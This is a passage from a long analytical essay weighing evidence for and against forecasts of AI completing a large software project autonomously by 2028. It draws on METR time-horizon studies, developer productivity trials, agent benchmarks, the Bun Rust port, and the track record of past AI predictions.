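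That objection is strong against using the horizon to measure what AI can do at work, but weaker against using the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace as on cleaner ones. If messiness divides the horizon by a constant factor, it delays the date by a fixed number of doublings. A factor of ten would mean a delay of 3.3 doublings, which is 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 23 months if it doubles every seven.

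A factor of ten may be realistic for another reason. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers who were new to the task, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* notes that an expert in the field might finish up to ten times as fast. If the invented project would take 500 hours for an engineer who already knows the client's systems, it may correspond to 5,000 hours on METR's scale. At four months per doubling, the 50% horizon would then reach the project's length at the end of 2028 instead of November 2027, almost exactly on the deadline.

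Naam's own starting point is lower still. He uses company data to estimate an 80% horizon on real internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Going from 16 minutes to 500 hours takes almost eleven doublings, so even with a four-month doubling time, the horizon wouldn't reach 500 hours until 2030. Naam also argues that this real-work horizon is growing more slowly than METR's. If he is right, the delay gets longer over time instead of staying a fixed number of months, which makes the researcher's extrapolation much less convincing.

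METR had few long tasks to test these possibilities with. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. The January set had 31 longer tasks, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. All of the tasks were in software engineering or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same idea to other domains and found similar growth in several kinds of intellectual work, but much shorter horizons for operating a computer through its screen and much slower improvement in self-driving.

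In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results for publicly available models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

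These results support the researcher's view of the trend and the skeptic's view of what it covers. Designing a useful evaluation is like working out what the client needs in the invented project. If models improve more slowly at designing evaluations than at coding, evaluation design could hold up the rest of the work.

METR has also compared AI systems with people by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, starting from a version that volunteers had already improved many times. The horizons of six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300, and a model was a better buy than people only on budgets below its horizon. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, the invented project would cost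 $75,000 in labor alone. The result is a reason to doubt that success on small jobs carries over to large ones, although the event sets no limit on cost and METR calls its estimate of human costs very uncertain.

### When insiders misjudge their own speed

Researchers usually base their forecasts partly on their experience of working with the systems. In a 2025 randomized trial, METR tested how far people can trust that kind of experience. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Random assignment matters because developers would otherwise have chosen AI for the tasks where they expected it to help.

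The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes, actually needed 119, and afterwards believed they had needed about 80.

The trial shows that skilled people can be wrong about the direction of an effect they experienced for hours. Economists and machine-learning experts were further off than the developers when METR asked them for forecasts. They expected AI to cut the time needed by nearly 40%. The trial does not show that AI slows programmers down in general, because these developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and the tools dated from early 2025.

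METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a longer-term replication of its first trial, and METR published early results in February 2026. Developers who returned from that trial took about 18% less time with AI, while newly recruited ones took about 4% less. Both groups' confidence intervals included zero effect and a slight slowdown.

The new figures were hard to interpret because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them unaided. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore probably missing from the data. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once while doing something else, so it was unclear how many hours each task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably helping developers more than it had in early 2025,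 but that the data were only weak evidence of how much more.

The trial is a reason to discount a researcher's feeling of working faster, but not the time-horizon trend, which METR derives from scored tasks. When a researcher gives the invented event a 60% chance, it is therefore worth asking how much of that estimate depends on personal experience.

Employees of AI companies can also think AI speeds up their work more than measurements show. Infobae reported that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, partly because employees gave them little thought and partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. A programmer who writes code ten times as fast but still has to wait for the same experiments may hardly speed up the project.

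### Who becomes an insider, and what insiders see

People who expect AI to transform the world soon have more reason to work in AI than people who don't, so the opinions of people in the field are not a random sample. The field's forecasters and evaluators also know one another. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR shares a coworking space in Berkeley with AI safety groups, one floor below the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts draw on METR's data. Witkin makes a related complaint about the horizon, that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its peers.

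Such closeness makes shared errors more likely, but it does not show which way the errors go. In three cases, people immersed in the subject expected too little of AI. In January 2026 a forecaster who now works at METR predicted the year's progress in software engineering, and by February the predictions already seemed much too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Zvi reports that METR's team, before its study of Anthropic, had not expected AI to speed up research substantially, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

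The commercial incentive is easier to see. The Indian Express describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing for the longest time horizon, while investors study METR's chart for signs that the boom will continue. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free computing credits. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could help competitors. That may well be true, but the removal leaves outsiders unable to check the claim that matters most to them.

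Companies do sometimes publish figures that make their systems look less capable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both figures had at least doubled since March, which could help OpenAI sell its products, but they also mean that the agents failed at more than half of these tasks. A researcher's forecast deserves more trust when it rests on published data like these than when it rests on results that only the company has seen.

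An insider with no financial interest could still get a distorted picture from a narrow job. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that run its finished models. Someone who mostly monitors training runs would see AI do most of the work, while a colleague who writes code for those systems would see it fail three times in four, so their honest reports would differ. The invented project mixes many kinds of work, so a researcher whose 60% comes from the kind that AI does best should expect the rest of the project to take longer.

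## From test scores to finished work

Rising test scores support the researcher's forecast only if the tests measure the difficulty that the skeptic has in mind. As Lee pointed out, benchmark tasks are usually better defined and easier to check than real work, because this makes scoring easy and consistent. Designers also leave out colleagues and clients, who would behave differently in every run. They tend to supply a small, tidy set of files, whereas an engineer on a three-month project may inherit ten-year-old code that only two people understand. A high score can therefore leave much of the job untested, even apart from the faulty questions that some benchmarks contain. Tests can be harder than work in one respect, because most don't allow asking what the client meant or proposing something simpler, as an engineer can.

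*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, shows how much the score can change when designers add back some of the missing difficulty. The original OSWorld tests whether an AI system can operate a desktop computer on tasks that take a person about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores 83.5% on a corrected version. The new benchmark has 108 tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours. One task is to file an expense claim. The system has to find the right amounts among messy receipts, get an employee's details from an old report, react to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

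On these tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit, which is spread over about 27 checkpoints per task, but it got everything right on only 20.6% of the tasks. Those completed tasks account for 20.6 points of the 54.8, so the other 79.4% of tasks earned only about 43% of their credit on average, and most of them were far from finished. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but none of those that take over 163 minutes.

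The systems handled individual clicks and commands well. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, and did not check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. This makes it less likely that a system will rescue a long project by catching its own errors, at least for the models available in June 2026. Scores for newer systems are harder to interpret because researchers do not always run the whole test. *RSIAgent* (2026), for instance, reports results only on the 82 tasks that run offline.

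These results are consistent with METR's much longer time horizons, which cover software and research tasks rather than work done through a graphical interface. The hypothetical 500-hour project is a software project, so OSWorld 2.0 is poor evidence about when AI could complete it. It is better evidence that success on short, self-contained tasks can be a very poor guide to success on longer ones in the same field.

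### Where the extra code goes

Programmers already use AI on real projects, so we can compare how much more code they write with how much more software they finish. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) makes this comparison for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

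| Measure of output | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to the shared code) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data are not enough to tell which. The study also does not cover software that companies build for their own use, which would include many three-month projects.

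Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed for parallel computing, explains why a large speedup in one part of a job can produce a small speedup overall. If a share *p* of the job becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For example, if 60% of a job becomes ten times faster, the job takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its former time, so it is about 2.2 times faster. Even if the 60% took no time, the job would be only 2.5 times faster, because the other 40% would take as long as before.

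The model that Demirer and colleagues use has a similar limit. It combines what AI produces at one stage with the human effort needed at the next. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25, meaning that neither is a good substitute for the other. If, for illustration, both start at 1 and carry equal weight, output is ((*X*^−3 + *H*^−3)/2)^(−1/3), where *X* is the AI output and *H* the human effort. Doubling *X* raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of *X* raises it by only 26%. However, the estimate comes from the same shrinking gains that it is supposed to explain, so it summarizes the pattern and is not separate evidence that human effort is the cause.

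*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the human stages more closely. It tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

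Part of that rise would probably have happened anyway. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate was that adopting AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain gains. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues think its results are closer to an upper bound than to an average.

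Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues describe the share that developers merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%, so the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. These measures would miss faults that nobody had noticed yet, and people were looking less closely. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment from about 39% to 21%. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and automated reviewers took over much of the checking.

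A company can therefore change the part of the job that Amdahl's law treats as fixed. Suppose that review accounts for 10 of the 40 percentage points in the slow part of the earlier calculation. If the extra code doubles the time spent on review, the job becomes only 1.8 times faster instead of 2.2. If AI takes over the review and does it ten times faster, the job becomes 2.7 times faster. Automated review may save work or only postpone it, depending on what it misses.

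Evidence from other companies is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations and finds that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. He et al. found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that they merge faster on average than human ones, but this may partly reflect easier assignments. He et al. compared pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, so their result is more informative about delays in review.

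AI also seems to help less with older code. In codebases the company had started since 2022, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44%, but in older ones the gain was 12% and not statistically significant. That fits METR's trial, in which experienced developers working on mature projects were slower with AI. But the newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not be the reason for the difference.

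### Two rejected papers and a successful port

People were still directing the work in all of this evidence. The invented event requires a system to work without that direction, so a system that did 60% of the project ten times faster would still not bring the event about. How a system performs when it works alone on a long project is more relevant to the event.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could produce finished research papers. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of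 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts, with human help only for matters such as credentials and a bug in the software that ran the agents. This surprised the collaborators. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The rejections surprised them less, because their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%.

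The agents lacked judgment about the research. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, weak experiments. The AI reviewer built into the setup never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent, so a lack of money does not explain the failure. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, although that agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

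Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue elsewhere that AI is a normal technology, helped lead the study, and the paper acknowledges that some of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They published the reviews so that others could check them. The paper also mentions an earlier experiment in which a similar setup with an older model built and released an iPhone app on its own, so it is hard to read the result as a general failure at long projects.

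The most impressive case on the researcher's side is the port, or translation, of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, and the original had 535,496 lines of code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he did theiob with Claude. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and Sumner was the only engineer supervising them. After 11 days the new version passed the full set of tests on every platform. The work cost about $165,000 at public prices.

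Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At 2,000 hours a year each, that is 6,000 hours, or twelve times the length of the invented project. He created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which owns it, so he is not a neutral source. But the result is in use. The programmer Willison (2026) found the names of Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on Bun.

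Several things made the task easier. The old program served as an almost complete specification, since the new one only had to behave the same way. In other projects, knowledge of what the program should do may exist only in people's heads. Bun's tests also contained over a million individual checks, and they were written in a third language, so they worked on either version.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents translated the code in about two days, but none of it compiled, and fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took about another 12 hours. Making the program run and pass its tests took much of the remaining time. The port still introduced 19 known faults, mostly where code looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. All have since been fixed.

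The agents received plenty of criticism in both the Bun port and the research projects. In the port, a failed test showed which behavior had to change, and the agents could try again until the test passed. In the research projects, the criticism was that the whole plan was weak, which no small change could fix. Agents may therefore be able to complete a long project if its goal can be broken into checks beforehand, but be unable to complete a much shorter one if someone has to decide along the way what a good result would look like.

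Even with a satisfied client, the port would not count as the invented event, because Sumner was too involved. He spent three hours working out the translation rules with Claude, then supervised the work for most of the 11 days. When the copies of Claude began undoing each other's changes, he had the instructions rewritten. But a 500-hour project could need much less supervision if the client wanted a smaller port and already had thorough tests. The researcher's 60% is easier to defend if such a project counts than if the client had to start with a vague idea for a new product.

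### Difficulty inside and outside the model

Some of the remaining difficulty comes from the model's own errors, such as forgetting a constraint or sticking to a bad plan, which a better model may fix. Other difficulties would remain even with a perfect model. Reviewers have limited time, a hospital may not release its patient data, and somebody may have to install a sensor before the software can use it. Skeptics often list both kinds together, but a trend in model capability is evidence about only the first.

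Companies review code because it may be wrong, so better models should reduce the need for review, but only after a company has seen enough good work from them to trust them. A legal requirement for a person to sign off would remain however good the code became.

Putting a skilled person under the same restrictions as the AI system can help show whether an obstacle is in the model or outside it. If the person fails too, the obstacle is probably outside the model. In OSWorld 2.0, two people completed each task from start to finish before it entered the benchmark, so missing access or information cannot explain most of the failures.

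Another approach is to keep the model and change its surroundings. An experimenter could give the same system access to the client's data, or a reviewer who replies within an hour, and see how many more projects it finishes. A large increase would suggest that the obstacles were outside the model. Kirgis and colleagues tried one such change when they extended the deadline by 24 hours for papers the agents had already submitted. The papers still fell short, which suggests that the problem was in the model, though the software around it may have contributed.

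The reverse experiment keeps the surroundings and changes the model. In OSWorld 2.0's best setup, completion rose from 18.2% with Claude Opus 4.7 to 20.6% with Opus 4.8, a difference of only two or three tasks. Comparing models several generations apart would be more informative. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the gain grew from 1.51 times after three months of AI use to 1.99 times after nine, but developers gained experience as the models improved. The estimated effect was as large for an invented release date as for the real ones. Giving each new model to a random half of the developers first would separate the effect of better models from that of experience.

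Delays also look different depending on their cause. If AI-written code is repeatedly sent back to its author, the problem is probably the code, whereas code that waits for a reviewer and then passes indicates a shortage of reviewers. He and colleagues found longer reviews but no more rounds of revision, which suggests that the constraint is reviewers' time. If newer tools are taking over the later stages of software work, releases should eventually start to catch up with commits. So far they have not. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, while all three kinds of tool together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%.

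Outside obstacles should lower the probability of the invented event only a little, because a single willing client can grant access to the data and answer questions promptly. The skeptic's 11% is therefore too low if it rests mainly on slow reviewers and missing permissions. A helpful client can do much less about systems that lose track of what the client asked for, so if the 11% rests on that problem, the forecast depends on how soon better models stop making that mistake.

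## Where past AI forecasts were too optimistic and too pessimistic

Skeptics can cite AI pioneers who promised thinking machines within a decade or two and never delivered them, while researchers can cite recent milestones that arrived years before most forecasters expected. The table lists well-known errors of both kinds. A forecast is "too optimistic" if it put an event too early and "too pessimistic" if it put it too late, whether or not the forecaster wanted the event to happen.

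| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | A computer is world chess champion within ten years | A computer beat the champion in 1997 | Too optimistic |
| 1965 | Herbert Simon | Machines can do any work a person can within twenty years | Not by 1985 | Too optimistic |
| 1965 | Hubert Dreyfus | Progress in chess programs and other AI is stalling | A program beat Dreyfus at chess in 1967 | Too pessimistic on chess |
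| 1970 | Marvin Minsky, as quoted in Life magazine | A machine has average human intelligence in three to eight years | Not by 1978 | Too optimistic |
| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton | AI outperforms radiologists within five years, so training should stop | The number of American radiologists grew | Too optimistic about the job |
| 2021 | Professional forecasters in a contest | The best score on the MATH test is 12.7% in June 2022 | 50.3% | Too pessimistic |
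| 2022 | Superforecasters in a tournament | 2.3% chance of Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold-medal score in July 2025 | Too pessimistic |
| December 2024 | AI researchers in a survey | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem around 2054 | Computer-checked proofs in autumn 2026 | Too pessimistic |
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | The first AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Disputable, but mostly not | Too optimistic |
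| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Not across the industry | Too optimistic |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*, a scenario | AI systems take over AI research during 2027 | Progress at 65%, later 70–90%, of the scenario's pace | Somewhat too optimistic so far |

Forecasts usually become famous because they were badly wrong, so a list of famous forecasts like this one cannot show how often forecasters are wrong or in which direction. Surveys and tournaments are better evidence because the organizers choose the questions beforehand and keep all the answers.

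### Early promises of human-level machines

When Simon and Newell made their chess forecast, they had recently written a program that proved theorems in logic. They and Minsky knew the systems of their day as well as anyone. But those systems worked on small, well-defined problems, which a program could solve by searching through the possibilities. On larger problems, the number of possibilities grew much faster than computing power, so early successes were a poor guide to how much work remained. Minsky later said that Life magazine had misquoted him, but Simon's forecasts are in his own publications.

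Dreyfus, a philosopher, made the skeptic's case in a 1965 report for RAND that compared AI to alchemy. He argued that good chess players see at once which few moves deserve attention, and that programs had no such ability. After losing to a program two years later, he said he had only been describing the programs of 1965. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, without the ability Dreyfus had described, by examining some 200 million positions a second. A list of obstacles in a current dispute can have the same flaw, because an AI system may lack a human ability and still be able to do the job.

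In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. The most common prediction was that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Experts gave much the same dates as non-experts, and predictions that had already failed looked no different from those still open, so a forecaster's expertise was no reason to trust the date.

However, the collection doesn't show that people are generally too optimistic about AI. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was bound to be too early, and no prediction could yet be shown to be too late. The same is true of predictions about any milestone that hasn't been reached.

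### Radiologists, agents and 90% of code

Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. The number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and hospitals still had too few. That grade is based on what happened to the job, but much of Hinton's remark was about performance. His worst mistake may have been to assume that a program that read scans better could replace radiologists. A program may read one kind of scan better than a radiologist without being able to do the rest of the job, such as choosing examinations and discussing results with other doctors.

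The same site had settled five of its eleven forecasts by September 2026. It counted four as misses, including Amodei's, Altman's and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only hit was the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal. One success in five is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general, because the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions and relies on AI models to check its verdicts.

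Some of these forecasts were also worded too loosely to grade well. Altman wrote that agents "may" join the workforce, which allows for either outcome. Whether Amodei was right depends on whose code counts and on what people expected to follow from his forecast. If the GitHub developers whose code output rose 17.3-fold with AI tools still wrote as many lines themselves as before, AI wrote about 94% of their code. Amodei could have been right about them, even though they released only 30% more software.

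The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. He found that company leaders were mostly the only group that was too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. A delay of that size would be a small error in a forecast for 2028. But not all technology executives have been this close. Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis within a year, and six years later Tesla was nowhere near that number.

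### Grading a scenario

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI systems might automate AI research and then improve very quickly. When they first graded it, they found events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A later grading, which Todd cites, raised this to 70–90%.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, an event it places in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen around May 2028. At 70–90%, it would happen between June 2027 and February 2028. These dates assume a constant pace relative to the scenario, which is doubtful for the later part, where progress speeds up because AI systems do more and more of the research. If that effect is weaker than in the scenario, actual progress will fall further behind the scenario each year. A good record over the first eighteen months is therefore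 only weak support for the part of the scenario that skeptics object to most.

The grade may also be unfair to the authors. Todd points out that the scenario shows what they considered the most likely course of events, which came earlier than their median forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, and a little less in each later year. A scenario set in 2027 uses the most likely single year, but the forecaster still sees an 80% chance that the milestone won't arrive that year. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median AGI date of around 2031.

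The scenario underestimated how fast AI revenue would grow. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

### A contest that was wrong within a year

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, started a contest in August 2021 to see whether professional forecasters could predict AI benchmark scores. Forecasters from the platform Hypermind predicted the best score on four benchmarks for each June through 2025, with $5,000 in prizes for accuracy on each question. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

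| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognizing images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH score was 6.9% when the forecasters answered. The 50.3% result appeared on the day the question closed, so the forecast would have looked much better if the deadline had been one day earlier. But bad luck explains only part of the error. Steinhardt had paid a respected group of forecasters about $2,500 for a separate forecast, and 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, four years after the result appeared.

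Steinhardt thought most AI researchers would have predicted less accurately than the forecasters. He had no recorded predictions from them, but he had been surprised that the forecasters expected over 50% on MATH by 2025, and he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. Someone had told his group that the MATH test was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do at the time.

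Researchers seem to have learned from this. In mid-2022 Steinhardt recorded forecasts for the following year, and the results fell near the middle of his ranges, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Sarma and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, meaning their stated probabilities matched events more closely, while superforecasters still expected too little progress.

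The image benchmark was the only one of the four on which progress was slower than forecast. It measured whether a system keeps working when somebody tries to fool it, which is closer to the skeptic's idea of reliability than what the other three measured. The result suggests that reliability lags behind, though one benchmark in one year can't establish that.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. The organizers wanted to learn whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could persuade one another, and whether accuracy on short-term questions was correlated with particular views about the long term. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the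 participants did.

On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
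| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better here, but across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

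Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was about 0.01 million. Some of the experts' success on AI could therefore reflect a general confidence in their own fields that happened to be justified for AI.

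Individual participants in the tournament did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions favored simple rules because they were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median did slightly better than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

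The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried about AI as the least accurate ones. A forecaster's record on recent benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of whether they are right about 2050.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists.

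### Unsolved mathematics

The largest recorded error concerns mathematics. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for solving each. Only one had a recognized solution before 2026.

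AI Impacts had asked about these problems before, in its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the researchers expected all but six of 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years with at least 50% probability, including building a payment-processing website from scratch. They expected solving a Millennium problem to be among the last tasks to become feasible. They seem to have judged difficulty partly by how hard people find a task, which was understandable but misleading here.

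Two solutions have appeared with a computer-checked proof. The OpenAI statement *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced the first on September 8. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. OpenAI said about 10,000 AI agents had found a case where it does not. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result as a solution, though a controversial one. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, questioned whether OpenAI had used their unpublished work. OpenAI denied that it had.

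The proof looks good but is not yet confirmed. Three days after the announcement, the Clay Institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would take its time over a review. OpenAI had supplied a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the two versions do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, so the mismatch probably isn't fatal. OpenAI's solution also relies on an outside force that stirs the fluid, which the prize rules allow. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a solution without such a force, but they have not released a data file that others need to check it.

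On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, and it was about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later. The certificate means that the code proves the statement typed into it and that this statement correctly expresses the hypothesis. Programmers have written Lean's checker in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a fault in one version is unlikely to recur in another. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) adds that one team compressed the proof to some 76,000 lines and also found it correct.

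Nobody has read the whole Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the prize remains undecided. In International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Institute's president says that the prize rules, which require two years in print and general acceptance among mathematicians, date from before AI. The proof was a collaboration, since the article also reports that Alpöge chose the approach and that Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

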